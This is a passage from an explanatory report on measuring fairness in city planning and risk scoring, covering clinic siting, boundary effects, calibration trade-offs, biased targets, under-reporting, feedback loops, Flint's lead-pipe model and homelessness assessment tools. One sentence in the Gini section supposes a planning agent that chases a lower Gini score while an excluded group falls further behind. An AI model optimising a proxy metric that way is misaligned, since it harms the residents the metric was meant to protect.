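A planning tool also needs a measure that it can optimise quickly. Horton and colleagues cite an older test in which a standard solver had to choose 10 of 60 possible facility sites. The solver could minimise the longest distance in 20 seconds. For the Gini, it failed to solve every test problem within two hours, though on a Pentium IV computer.

Their own method looks for the plan with the lowest sum of the exponentials, which is also the plan with the lowest K. A computer can calculate each exponential before the search begins. The software has to fix k in advance, but it can run again with a better estimate. The method worked on a New York problem with more than 200 million yes-or-no variables. The resulting plans brought the worst-off residents much closer to a facility and kept the average distance close to the best possible. So slow computation is no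 longer a reason for planners to use the mean instead of a fairer measure.

### Who gets the long journeys?

Every measure in the table except the group gap gives the same result no matter which residents have the long journeys. If Foundry and Hillcrest swapped journey times under the north plan, so that Foundry's took 10 minutes and Hillcrest's took 40, the Gini and Kolm-Pollak results would not change because the list of times would be the same. But the excluded group's journeys would go from 13.3 minutes longer than everyone else's to 1.7 minutes shorter.

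This is why the Gini can improve while a historically excluded group falls further behind. If the city switches from the south plan to the north plan, the Gini drops from 0.28 to 0.24. But the excluded group's mean time rises from 25.3 to 36 minutes, while everyone else's falls from 23.2 to 22.7. A planning agent rewarded for a lower Gini would make that switch.

Analysts can calculate the Gini without knowing who lives where, which is part of its appeal. *Equity Scores for Public Transit Lines from Open-Data and Accessibility Measures* (2022) uses it partly because detailed social data are hard to obtain. That is a fair reason when no such data exist, but the score cannot show whether a plan continues past discrimination.

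The concentration index takes into account who bears a burden by ranking people by income instead of by travel time. It runs from −1, if the poorest person bears all of the burden, to 1, if the richest does. The north plan scores −0.24, so its long journeys fall mainly on poorer people. The south plan scores 0.03, which looks almost perfectly fair despite Quarry's 55-minute journeys. Quarry is in the middle of the income ranking, so its journeys have no effect on the balance between rich and poor.

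Another option is to split total inequality into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The Gini doesn't split cleanly this way, but the generalised entropy index does, so Lyu, Lu and colleagues (2022) built the planning tool in *IF-City* around it. In one version, the index is half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. When the city switches from south to north, that index falls from 0.21 to 0.11, but the part between the excluded group and everyone else rises from 0.001 to 0.027.

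A small gap between groups can also be misleading. Under the south plan the gap is only 2.1 minutes, yet 500 members of the excluded group live in Quarry and travel for 55 minutes. The city could also close a gap by making everyone else's journey longer. Calculating a Kolm-Pollak time for each group solves some of these problems, because it penalises long journeys within the group. With a = 1, the excluded group's time is 30.3 minutes under the south plan, against 26.9 for everyone else. Under the north plan the times are 36.8 and 25.1 minutes.

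Sometimes the more urgent question is whether people can reach the clinic at all. Karner, Pereira and Farber (2025), in *Advances and pitfalls in measuring transportation equity*, distinguish unequal access from "accessibility poverty", in which people cannot meet their daily needs. A planner could measure it by counting the residents who live more than 30 minutes from the clinic, which gives 1,000 under the south plan and 3,000 under the north plan. With a 45-minute limit, the count stays at 1,000 under the south plan but falls to zero under the north plan. The limit should therefore come from evidence about when people stop going to the clinic, and the city should set it before comparing sites.

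For a city that wants to repair past exclusion, the group figures matter most here, and the south plan does better on them. That plan would still leave Quarry badly served, so a bus from Quarry to the clinic might improve fairness more than further argument about the value of a.

### How boundaries change the answer

These results also depend on where the city draws district boundaries. Suppose officials report Hillcrest and Quarry as a single district and give everyone there the district's average time, 37.5 minutes under the south plan and 22.5 under the north plan, even though nobody's actual journey has changed.

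| Measure | South plan, five areas | North plan, five areas | South plan, four areas | North plan, four areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time | 55 min | 40 min | 37.5 min | 40 min |
| Range | 40 min | 30 min | 22.5 min | 25 min |
| Excluded group compared with everyone else | 2.1 min behind | 13.3 min behind | 3.8 min ahead | 9.2 min behind |

The south plan now scores better on the longest time and the range. It also seems to favour the excluded group. Most of that group's members in the merged district live in Quarry, and the district average understates Quarry's journey times because it includes Hillcrest's short journeys.

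Measured inequality can change with the size and boundaries of the areas used, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Larger areas tend to hide inequality because averaging removes the differences inside them. Sheriff and Maguire point out that an analyst who uses only group averages can make a society look more equal by sorting people into fewer groups, and with one group it looks perfectly equal. Horton and colleagues give an example in which half of an area's residents travel 1 unit and half travel 100. The Kolm-Pollak result is 50.5, the same as the mean, if the analyst averages the distances first, and 62.4 if the two halves are kept separate.

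A city can be divided into areas at several scales. *Bus Service Level and Horizontal Equity Analysis*, a study of Palma in Spain, uses 88 neighbourhoods, 245 census sections and 3,012 property blocks. In *The impacts of the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP) on social equity*, Javanmard, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how reliable public transport was for different social groups and found that the level of aggregation can significantly change the results.

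The best protection against boundaries that favour a particular plan is to fix the areas before anyone sees the scores. In *Freeze, Validate, Report*, Teusch and Keszöcze (2026) set a single grid in advance to test seven methods for placing 200 transport stations, using taxi trips in Porto and ride-hail trips in Chicago. For each trip, they added the distances from its start and its end to the nearest station. They then found the total distance within which 90% of each group's trips fell, and chose the plan with the lowest figure for the worst-served group.

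The winning plan in Porto had a distance of 872 metres for the worst-served group and 805 metres overall. In Chicago, a simple grid of stations won, with distances of 1,656 and 1,404 metres. But with 600 candidate sites instead of 300, the winning method changed in both cities, so the list of possible sites can matter as much as the fairness measure.

The reporting grid had little influence on their choice, because differences between grid cells counted only if plans tied on two other measures. The grid would matter much more in a city that ranked plans by the gap between districts. Such a city should use the smallest areas its data allow and then repeat the comparison with larger ones. Small areas have limits too, since income data, for example, are often public only as area averages.

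### When a score predicts need

Travel times are fairly easy to calculate for any site, but a predictive model has to estimate an unknown outcome, such as which homeless applicants will end up in hospital if they are not housed. Its errors can affect some groups more than others.

Suppose the city has 70 supportive homes and 200 applicants, 100 from Docks and 100 from Quarry. An applicant is "in need" if they would go to hospital within a year if left without a home. The model estimates each applicant's risk at either 80% or 20%, and the city houses everyone who scores 80%.

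| | Docks | Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scored 80% | 50, of whom 40 are in need | 20, of whom 16 are in need |
| Applicants scored 20% | 50, of whom 10 are in need | 80, of whom 16 are in need |
| Total in need | 50 | 32 |
| In need but not housed | 10 | 16 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 50% |

The score is calibrated in both places, meaning that 80% of the people who score 80% are in need, as are 20% of those who score 20%. The false-negative rate, the share of people in need whom the score misses, is far higher in Quarry, where need is less common and half of the people in need are among the many applicants with low scores. The false-positive rate, the share of people not in need who get a home anyway, is 20% in Docks and 6% in Quarry.

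Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three fairness conditions almost always conflict. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group. The second is that people in need have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people not in need also have the same average score in both groups.

A little algebra shows why all three rarely hold together. Let p be the share of a group that is in need, u the average score of those in need and v the average score of the rest. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so

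pu + (1 − p)v = p, or (1 − p)v = p(1 − u).

The equation can hold for two groups with the same u and v only if the prediction is perfect (u is 1 and v is 0) or both groups have the same rate of need, p. In the example, u is 0.68 in Docks and 0.50 in Quarry.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions. If a "yes" is equally reliable in two groups with different rates of need, an imperfect rule cannot also give both groups the same false-negative rate and the same false-positive rate. Both results apply to human judgement as well as software. The best-known dispute was over COMPAS, a score used in US courts. Critics showed that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. Defenders replied that it was calibrated for both races, and Kleinberg and colleagues explain that both sides could be right.

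### What this means for scarce housing

The theorem does not establish which kind of fairness a city should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. It also does not make every gap unavoidable. A more accurate model could find more of the people in need in Quarry, and the conflict between the kinds of fairness shrinks as predictions approach perfect accuracy.

The city could also use its current model and make the false-negative rates roughly equal by giving 37 homes to Docks and 33 to Quarry. It would have to turn away 13 people from Docks who scored 80% and house 13 from Quarry who scored 20%. About 41% of the people in need in each place would then go without a home, but the city would house about 48 people in need instead of 56. Some people would accept this to avoid neglecting Quarry, while others would give each home to whoever is most likely to need it. The second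 view seems stronger if the scores are right, because equal rates would leave about eight more people in need without a home.

When there are too few homes, the city will also miss some people in need, whatever scoring rule it uses. If it had only 35 homes and held a lottery among the high scorers, it would miss about 60% of the people in need in Docks and 75% in Quarry. With 200 homes, it would miss nobody. An audit that reports only the gap between groups could distract from the shortage.

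The argument for following the scores also depends on the recorded rates of need being correct. If people in Quarry rarely went to hospital because it took them an hour to get there, their records would understate their need, and the model would give them low scores. The scores would still match the records, so a calibration test would not reveal the error. Nor would the false-negative rate, which counts only people recorded as being in need.

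## What do models learn from records of unequal service?

Any predictive model trained on past records can fail the way the hospital model did in Quarry, because records reflect how a city served people as well as what they needed. Residents may not report a problem, the model's target variable may measure past service instead of need, or the model's decisions may determine which data the city collects next. These faults need different remedies, and ordinary accuracy tests can miss all of them.

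### Problems that nobody reports

New York's 311 line, which takes requests for city services, receives more than three million reports a year. If few reports come from one neighbourhood, the count alone doesn't show whether its streets are in good condition or its residents aren't calling.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used repeat reports to estimate how long problems go unreported. They studied 223,416 public requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, all sent to the city's parks department, where Bhandaram worked. Nobody records when a branch falls, but the first report shows that it has, and the researchers can then count how often other people report the same branch. If people report it at a steady rate of λ a day, the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days.

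The basic estimate is

λ = repeat reports ÷ days of observation.

Repeat reports are counted from the first report until the city inspects or fixes the problem, or for 100 days at most. Suppose ten fallen branches in one neighbourhood each wait 20 days for an inspector, and residents send 20 repeat reports in that time. The reporting rate λ is then 20/200, or 0.1 a day, so a new branch would go unreported for about ten days. The first reports don't count towards λ, because the city knows only about branches that someone has reported at least once.

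The full model also adjusts for the type of problem, the risk it poses and the condition and size of the tree. These are its estimates of the average wait for a first report:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The gaps between smaller areas were wider. People in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems about three times as fast as people in parts of Queens. Reporting was faster in places with more white residents, more graduates and higher incomes, even after the researchers allowed for population density. Places with faster reporting had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree, so counting incidents per tree would not have revealed these differences in speed.

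Slow reporting was only part of the delay. For the most dangerous problems, the typical time from occurrence to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so encouraging more calls there would do little.

The parks department was considering three changes in response to the study: ranking problems by when they probably began instead of when someone first reported them, putting more staff into neighbourhoods where reports come late, and sending inspectors to look for unreported problems. Liu and colleagues write that their estimates were already informing the department's decisions, but they do not measure whether this shortened any delays.

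The method requires a city to log duplicate reports, and it works best for problems in public places, where strangers report independently. It is hard to apply to bed bugs in a flat because the people who might report them talk to one another. This is a serious limitation for housing, since often only one household knows about a broken boiler or a damp wall. In Chicago, the researchers again found large gaps and slower reporting where more residents were Black, but some of the other associations differed from New York's.

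### Equal damage, unequal repairs

Suppose a storm blocks 100 drains in each of two districts, Beacon and Eastfield. The average wait for a first report is 20 days in Beacon and 60 days in Eastfield, a threefold gap like the one in New York. After 30 days, the city counts the drains that residents have reported and pays for 60 repairs. If reports arrive at a steady rate, residents will have reported 78% of the drains in Beacon (1 − e^(−30/20)) and 39% in Eastfield (1 − e^(−30/60)).

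| | Beacon | Eastfield |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked drains | 100 | 100 |
| Drains with at least one report | 78 | 39 |
| Drains with at least two reports | 44 | 9 |
| Repairs, divided by number of reported drains | 40 | 20 |
| Repairs, after correcting for reporting | 30 | 30 |

Beacon gets twice as many repairs for the same damage. A model trained on these reports would predict that Beacon's drains block twice as often. It would also seem accurate if the city tested it against later reports instead of the drains themselves.

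Repeat reports widen the gap. If the city repaired only drains with at least two reports, perhaps to weed out mistakes, Beacon would get 44 repairs and Eastfield 9. New York's parks department gives priority to problems with more reports, though it also considers how hazardous each problem is.

To correct the split, the city can divide each district's count by the share of blocked drains that residents there report. This gives 78/0.78 = 100 and 39/0.39 = 100, so each district gets 30 repairs. But the correction gives only the number of blocked drains, not their locations. If the city could afford 90 repairs, Eastfield's half would be 45, but the city would know of only 39 blocked drains there, so inspectors would have to find the other six.

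### A target that measures past service

Complete reporting doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong outcome. The best-known example is a commercial model that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. The model did not use race. It predicted medical spending, since sicker people generally cost more to treat.

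Black patients, however, cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that practical barriers to care, lower trust and doctors' behaviour all contributed. The model therefore gave Black patients scores that were too low for how ill they were. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

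As in Quarry, a calibration test could not reveal the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that spending would also have passed a conventional validity check as a target, because hospitals measure it reliably.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those enrolled rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model was trained to predict spending, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The second model's top group accounted for 12.1% of the hospital's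 spending, compared with 16.5% for the first model's, but this difference matters only if the main aim is to find expensive patients.

Human review made little difference. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. This is reason to doubt that planning officers will correct a biased score just because they can overrule it.

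Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* reports that using a set of outcomes as the target cut the bias by 84% on the study's own measures, but correctly objects that this leaves the causes of unequal care in place. But a hospital can change a target much sooner than anyone can remove those causes, and the change gets help to sicker patients in the meantime.

A city could make the same mistake if it used past repair spending to predict which streets need work. A street that the city had neglected for decades would have little repair spending on record and get a low score. Homelessness assessments that count people's past contact with services raise a similar concern.

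*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a statistical check called AEquity that can help choose between targets. In a test on the spending case, it needed records for only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of three possible targets. But AEquity can only compare recorded outcomes, so a city that has only repair bills would first have to survey some of its streets.

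### When decisions produce the next data

Inspectors find faults only where they look. Suppose a city inspects 1,000 buildings a year across two districts of equal size. Dangerous faults affect 30% of buildings in Northgate and 20% in Southgate, and new faults replace the ones that owners fix. The city splits its inspections evenly in the first year, then divides them each year in proportion to the number of faults it found in each district the year before.

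| Year | Northgate inspections | Faults found | Southgate inspections | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 150 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 600 | 180 | 400 | 80 |
| 3 | 692 | 208 | 308 | 62 |
| 4 | 771 | 231 | 229 | 46 |
| 5 | 835 | 251 | 165 | 33 |

Northgate has 60% of the faults, so the split in year 2 matches the need. But the extra inspections in Northgate find extra faults, which the city treats as a sign that Northgate needs even more inspections. By year 5, Southgate still has 40% of the faults but gets less than 17% of the inspections.

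*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that relying on past crime records can greatly exaggerate a tiny real difference between areas. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, and the chance of visiting an area depends on its share of the crimes recorded so far. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually makes almost all visits to the second. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a level that depends on luck and on the city's initial records, so past bias in those records can persist.

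The feedback loop works the same way in policing, where more visits may be a burden, as in building safety, where they may be a benefit. It can also affect welfare-fraud models if they learn only from cases that investigators chose to open.

One remedy is to compare rates instead of counts. In year 3, inspectors found faults in 208 of 692 buildings in Northgate and 62 of 308 in Southgate, which gives the true rates of 30% and 20%. Ensign and colleagues likewise stop the loop by correcting the model's input data without changing the model.

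A district's fault rate is reliable only if inspectors choose a representative sample of its buildings. If they go to the worst-looking buildings first, the rate will be too high. Choosing buildings at random avoids this. In year 5, the city could assign 200 of its 1,000 inspections at random across both districts and expect to find only about seven fewer faults.

Residents' reports also help, because they don't depend on where the city sends inspectors, but they only weaken the loop. If reports reflected the true rates and had the same weight as inspectors' findings, the formula from Ensign and colleagues implies that Northgate's share of inspections would settle at about 65%. If reports had only a tenth of the total weight, it would settle at about 84%. If Southgate's residents were slower to report faults, their district would get an even smaller share of inspections.

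### How a model found lead pipes in Flint

In Flint, Michigan, a model trained on poor records helped people whom the authorities had failed. In 2014, a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River to save money, and officials did not treat the water properly. The water corroded the service lines, which connect homes to the water main, and lead got into the drinking water. The city then had to replace the lead and galvanised-steel lines without knowing where they were.

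*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that city officials found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with some annotated maps. Of the 1,489 homes that these records listed as having copper lines, only 1,115 had lines made entirely of copper.

The first excavations were misleading in a different way. Crews found lead in 165 of 171 digs, but officials had chosen those homes partly because their water had high lead levels, and most were in three neighbourhoods. In late 2016, the researchers estimated that the city would need to replace 20,600 to 37,100 lines, but the eventual number was about 13,000. The selective digs probably explain part of the error, though the researchers were also unsure how many homes were occupied.

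The researchers asked for a cheaper way to check pipes across the city. A truck with a water jet and a vacuum hose could expose a line for about $250, compared with at least $2,500 for a full excavation. The city let the researchers choose most of the homes to inspect, and they picked a representative sample and some homes of particular interest. For later rounds, they designed a rule that gives homes a higher chance of inspection when the model's prediction about their pipes is less certain.

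The model estimated the probability of a hazardous line at each home, mainly from the home's age, value and location. A second statistical step pulled the estimates for precincts with few digs towards the city average. Replacement crews were then supposed to start with the homes most likely to have lead. Cheaper homes were more likely to have it, so a low house value moved a household up the list. Ranking flood walls by the value of the property they protect has the opposite effect.

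The model predicted what a pipe was made of, which crews could check by digging. The pipe's material did not depend on residents' complaints or past spending, and the wider inspections gave the model data from places where the city had not expected lead.

#### What happened when the city stopped using it

Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews had inspected 8,833 homes by the end of 2017 and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%. In 2018, a new contractor, AECOM, set the model's predictions aside. By mid-December it had explored 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, a hit rate of 15%.

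The change was partly political. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward and on every house in the chosen blocks, because residents complained, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." AECOM's project manager also doubted that people would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. But spreading the digs across the city moved them away from the lead pipes. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, they dug at only 163 homes and found lead at 156.

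A low hit rate is expensive. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, give the contractors' rates as $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that finds nothing to replace. If r is the hit rate, each replacement costs

$5,000 + $3,000 × (1/r − 1).

At a hit rate of 70%, this comes to about $6,300. At 15%, it is $22,000.

The drop from 70% to 15% overstates the model's effect. The 2017 crews worked in the areas with the most lead and might have done so without the model, and Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that they had less influence over replacements than over inspections. Some decline was also likely as the lead ran out, but lead remained in the Fifth Ward and in a precinct where the model predicted a 93% hit rate and crews did not dig in 2018. Webb and colleagues built the model, so they have an interest in its success, but their figures come from public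 excavation records.

The model's accuracy in testing is weaker evidence. It classified 91.6% of 1,606 test homes correctly, but the researchers had picked those homes at random, so some could have been next door to homes in the training data. *CityRep* (2026), a test of 11 general-purpose urban models in eight cities, found that random test samples inflate scores and can change which model ranks first. It holds back whole blocks of a city for testing instead. In later work, Webb and colleagues similarly kept training and test neighbourhoods separate.

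#### What followed

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, took Flint to court, and the city resumed using the model in 2019. The hit rate rose almost to its earlier level. Michigan Public (2019) reported in April that Weaver still wanted crews to check every line in the city.

Crews finished the work in the summer of 2026, about six years after the original target date. They had excavated about 31,930 addresses and replaced 11,600 lead lines, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026). They also capped nearly 1,400 more and found copper at nearly 19,000 addresses, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026). About 41% of the addresses therefore had lead. Estimates based on the old records were 10% to 20%, while the model's estimate was about 40%, according to the University of Michigan's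 *Getting the Lead Out*.

Since the city ended up digging almost everywhere, the model mainly affected how long people waited. Going first to the homes most likely to have lead pipes would have spared many families months or years with one. But Weaver had a good reason to check the other homes too, because any model misses some lead, and a family with a low score could otherwise have kept a lead pipe indefinitely. The city could have met both aims by starting with the likeliest homes and then checking the rest.

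Milwaukee faces a federal deadline to replace tens of thousands of lead pipes. It uses a University of Wisconsin index of neighbourhood disadvantage to decide where to focus, as the journalist Hongyu Liu (2026) reports in *How a UW tool helps Milwaukee decide which lead pipes to replace first*. Such an index can direct early work to people who have had the least help, but it cannot identify which homes have lead pipes. A city with records as poor as Flint's would also need to predict which pipes are lead or inspect them.

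## What have studies of housing priority and tenant scores found?

American cities have to rank homeless people by their need for housing, which nobody can check as directly as crews in Flint could check a prediction by digging up the pipe. Since 2012 the federal housing department, HUD, has required communities that take its homelessness money to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. The most widely used tool has been a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which uses a simple points formula and no machine learning.

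### How the VI-SPDAT scores people

The consultancy OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions built the VI-SPDAT from two earlier questionnaires. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes it as having 34 questions, mostly yes or no, about a person's history of homelessness, risks, daily life and health. Each adverse answer can add a point to a total that runs from 0 to 17, according to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023). Some questions share a point because there are more questions than points.

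Many of the interview questions are hard to answer honestly, such as whether people exchange sex for money, run drugs, share needles or sell their painkillers. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* that former clients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, worried that the 45-minute interview could retraumatise people.

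Suppose two men have the same illness and have spent the same number of years on the street. The first has a doctor and says he doesn't take his prescribed pills. He also admits to sharing needles and having unpaid fines. Those three answers add three points, for a total of 9. The second man has never seen a doctor, so he has no prescription. He also shares needles and has unpaid fines, but he doesn't say so because he thinks the interviewer might tell the police. He scores 6. In Los Angeles, which used a cut-off of 8 for supportive housing, only the first man would get priority.

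People who work with the questionnaire think this happens often. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), CESTTRR's report on a three-year research project in Los Angeles, describes a survey of 45 staff at 18 agencies. More than two thirds called the sensitivity of the questions a serious challenge, and 52% said the same of clients' trust. Only 6% thought the tool worked "very well" for Black clients, and only 13% thought so for white clients. Rice and Young (2025), in *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science*, add that the project's community partners thought Black clients, women and sexual minorities were under-reporting drug use, time in jail and violence against them. These are informed opinions and don't measure how much people actually hide.

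### Who scores higher, and who gets housed

Studies in several places have found that white clients score higher on average. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) used data from four communities, including Multnomah County in Oregon, and found significantly lower average scores for people of colour. MDHI's *How to Administer an Assessment for the Coordinated Entry Process*, a guide for staff, reports that race predicted the result on 11 of the questionnaire's 16 parts, and that most parts were skewed towards problems white people were more likely to report. In Allegheny County, across 4,323 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to the summer of 2020, Black clients averaged 7.5 and white clients 8.4.

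A gap in average scores doesn't prove bias. White clients in Allegheny were more often disabled, and 30% of them were chronically homeless, compared with 25% of Black clients. If white clients were in more danger, an accurate tool would give them higher scores. To account for this, the Los Angeles researchers compared the scores of people who later came to harm. Among them, Black and Latino clients had received lower scores than white clients, which is much better evidence that the tool misjudged them.

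Black clients scored lower in both Allegheny and Los Angeles, but their housing outcomes differed. In Allegheny, Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to get a place in a housing programme. Because of Black clients' lower scores, though, 14.5% of their assessments led to a place, compared with 17.6% for white clients. In Los Angeles, Black clients got permanent housing at a higher rate than everyone else. They made up 51% of the people who entered supportive housing from 2016 to late 2018, which was larger than their share of high scorers at any cut-off CESTTRR examined.

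The VI-SPDAT score was only one influence on who got housed in those years. About 14% of people in supportive housing had no score at all, and staff could decide that a score misrepresented someone. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) therefore oversimplifies when it describes the low scores as making Black people less likely to get permanent housing, though the scores may still have kept Black people out of places they would otherwise have had. The city later relied on the score less. It used to serve people in order of score, but by early 2024 anyone with 8 or more could get priority, depending on other factors.

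The tool also predicted risk poorly. Allegheny County found in 2018 that it did not identify the people at greatest risk, and that its scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. In Los Angeles, it did little better than guessing. CESTTRR suggests that it may still have been better than no tool, since staff who rely on their own impressions can also be wrong and biased.

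In December 2020, OrgCode told communities to phase out the VI-SPDAT. According to CESTTRR's summary of the announcement, OrgCode had meant the tool to replace queues, luck and rewards for good behaviour, but communities were not using it as intended. OrgCode also thought that arguing about one questionnaire distracted people from providing housing. Statistics were not its main stated reason, but it did express deep concern about racial equity, and Cheng and colleagues describe the withdrawal as partly a response to criticism. Some places have kept the tool. Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals* page for Santa Clara County, California, lists versions for adults, families and young people that were updated in June 2025.

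### How Los Angeles rebuilt the questionnaire

The CESTTRR team, mainly from the University of Southern California and the University of California, Los Angeles, kept the format of a short interview with points but changed the source of the points. The researchers linked 71,747 VI-SPDAT assessments of 54,543 people, from July 2015 to October 2018, to records from county agencies. They then used a statistical model to identify which answers were associated with later harm.

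First they needed a target variable. They chose it with officials and a community advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless. A person counted as harmed if at least one of these things happened within two years:

- an emergency or inpatient visit to a county health facility
- a stay in a county mental health crisis unit
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
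- death, as recorded by the coroner

Housing may have prevented some of the harm the model was meant to predict. If a very sick man got a flat and then stayed out of hospital, a model trained on his record would rate similar men as low risk. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened to housed people without the housing, and trained the model on those estimates. This method relies on the strong assumption that the county's records capture everything relevant about who got housed and who came to harm.

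The model was a lasso regression, which gives each answer a weight and sets many weights to zero. The team multiplied the weights by 100 and rounded them so that staff could still add up a score by hand. It also adjusted the training data to reduce differences between racial groups, and set aside 24,398 assessments for the final test.

#### What the test found

The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who came to harm has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

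They measured bias with a version of the false-negative rate that needs no cut-off. They turned each score into a predicted probability of harm, p, and averaged 1 − p over the people who did come to harm. If three such people had predicted risks of 40%, 50% and 48%, the rate would be (60 + 50 + 52)/3 = 54%. The VI-SPDAT's rate was also 54% for white clients, but it was 5.9 points higher for Black clients, so Black people who came to harm had been given lower predicted risks, on average, than white people who did.

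| Measure | VI-SPDAT | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| People harmed among the top-scoring tenth | 49% | 57% |
| Gap between Black and white clients | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap between Latino and white clients | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

The racial gaps almost vanished, while accuracy improved only modestly. A version optimised for accuracy alone reached 0.64, so closing the gaps meant giving up some of the possible improvement. A model using about 100 inputs from the county's own files, including people's past use of health, benefit and justice services, did much better, reaching 0.83.

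#### Which questions survived

The first version had nine questions. The community partners objected that it included too little about drugs and mental health, and the final version has 19. The researchers report that the additions did not meaningfully change accuracy or the racial gaps.

Los Angeles dropped the questions on whether people had been attacked, had an income, could wash and find food, had activities they enjoyed, or avoided care when they were ill. It also dropped questions about sex work and needle use. Oddly, it removed the direct questions about mental illness too, so mental illness now affects the score only through hospital stays, crisis services and self-harm.

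Most of the remaining answers earn one point. More than three months without permanent housing earns three, and more than 24 hours in police detention in the past six months earns five, out of a maximum of about 26. The large weight on detention makes sense statistically because jail is one of the outcomes the model predicts, but it also moves people who have been detained up the housing list. If police detain Black residents more often, this may partly explain why the racial gap closed, though CESTTRR doesn't report how much each question contributed.

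A more basic weakness of the test is that the researchers calculated the improvements by giving new points to answers to the old questions, although they had rewritten most of those questions to make them clearer and less threatening. They tried the new wording with 18 case managers and 49 clients but did not keep the clients' answers. Nearly all the clients were comfortable with the process, and 55% of the 30 who remembered the old questionnaire preferred the new one. These reactions are encouraging, but they don't establish that the new questions predict harm as well as the reweighted old ones did.

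CESTTRR recommends giving priority for supportive housing to people who score 17 or more, about 5% of those assessed in the old data. Under the VI-SPDAT, over 60% passed the cut-off of 8. The further below 17 the city sets the new cut-off, the smaller the gains in accuracy and fairness. But if people answer more openly, scores will rise, and more than 5% will reach 17.

#### Is it in use?

The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority has moved to the revised tool, at least officially. Rice, who helped lead the project, reported the change with Young in September 2025. The tool is now called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a notice for staff training sessions in April, describes it as the replacement for the adult VI-SPDAT.

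The change seems to have been gradual. In Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (December 2025), the committee asked the authority how the new system differs from the "current" one and whether a recent cut in the points threshold had filled empty supportive housing faster. The committee did not specify which questionnaire the threshold applied to.

Rice and Young wrote that the new tool's effect on who gets housed remained to be seen. That effect will be difficult to isolate, because placements could also change as a result of reorganisation or funding. LAist's *LA County launches new homelessness department* reports that the county has created a new department to take over from the authority. According to LAHSA, HUD announced in June 2026 that it would immediately suspend all its funding to the authority and the wider Los Angeles system.

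### Predicting harm from records in Allegheny County

Allegheny County stopped asking most people questions at all. In August 2020 it replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a set of three machine-learning models that read county records. Each model predicts whether one thing will happen in the next 12 months:

- a stay in jail
- an inpatient stay for mental health or addiction, paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
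- four or more emergency room visits paid for by Medicaid

The models draw on records of jail, courts, juvenile probation, child welfare, health care and earlier use of homeless services, along with age, household and neighbourhood data. They don't use race. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The county groups these scores into bands, adds them up and converts the total to a final score from 1 to 10.

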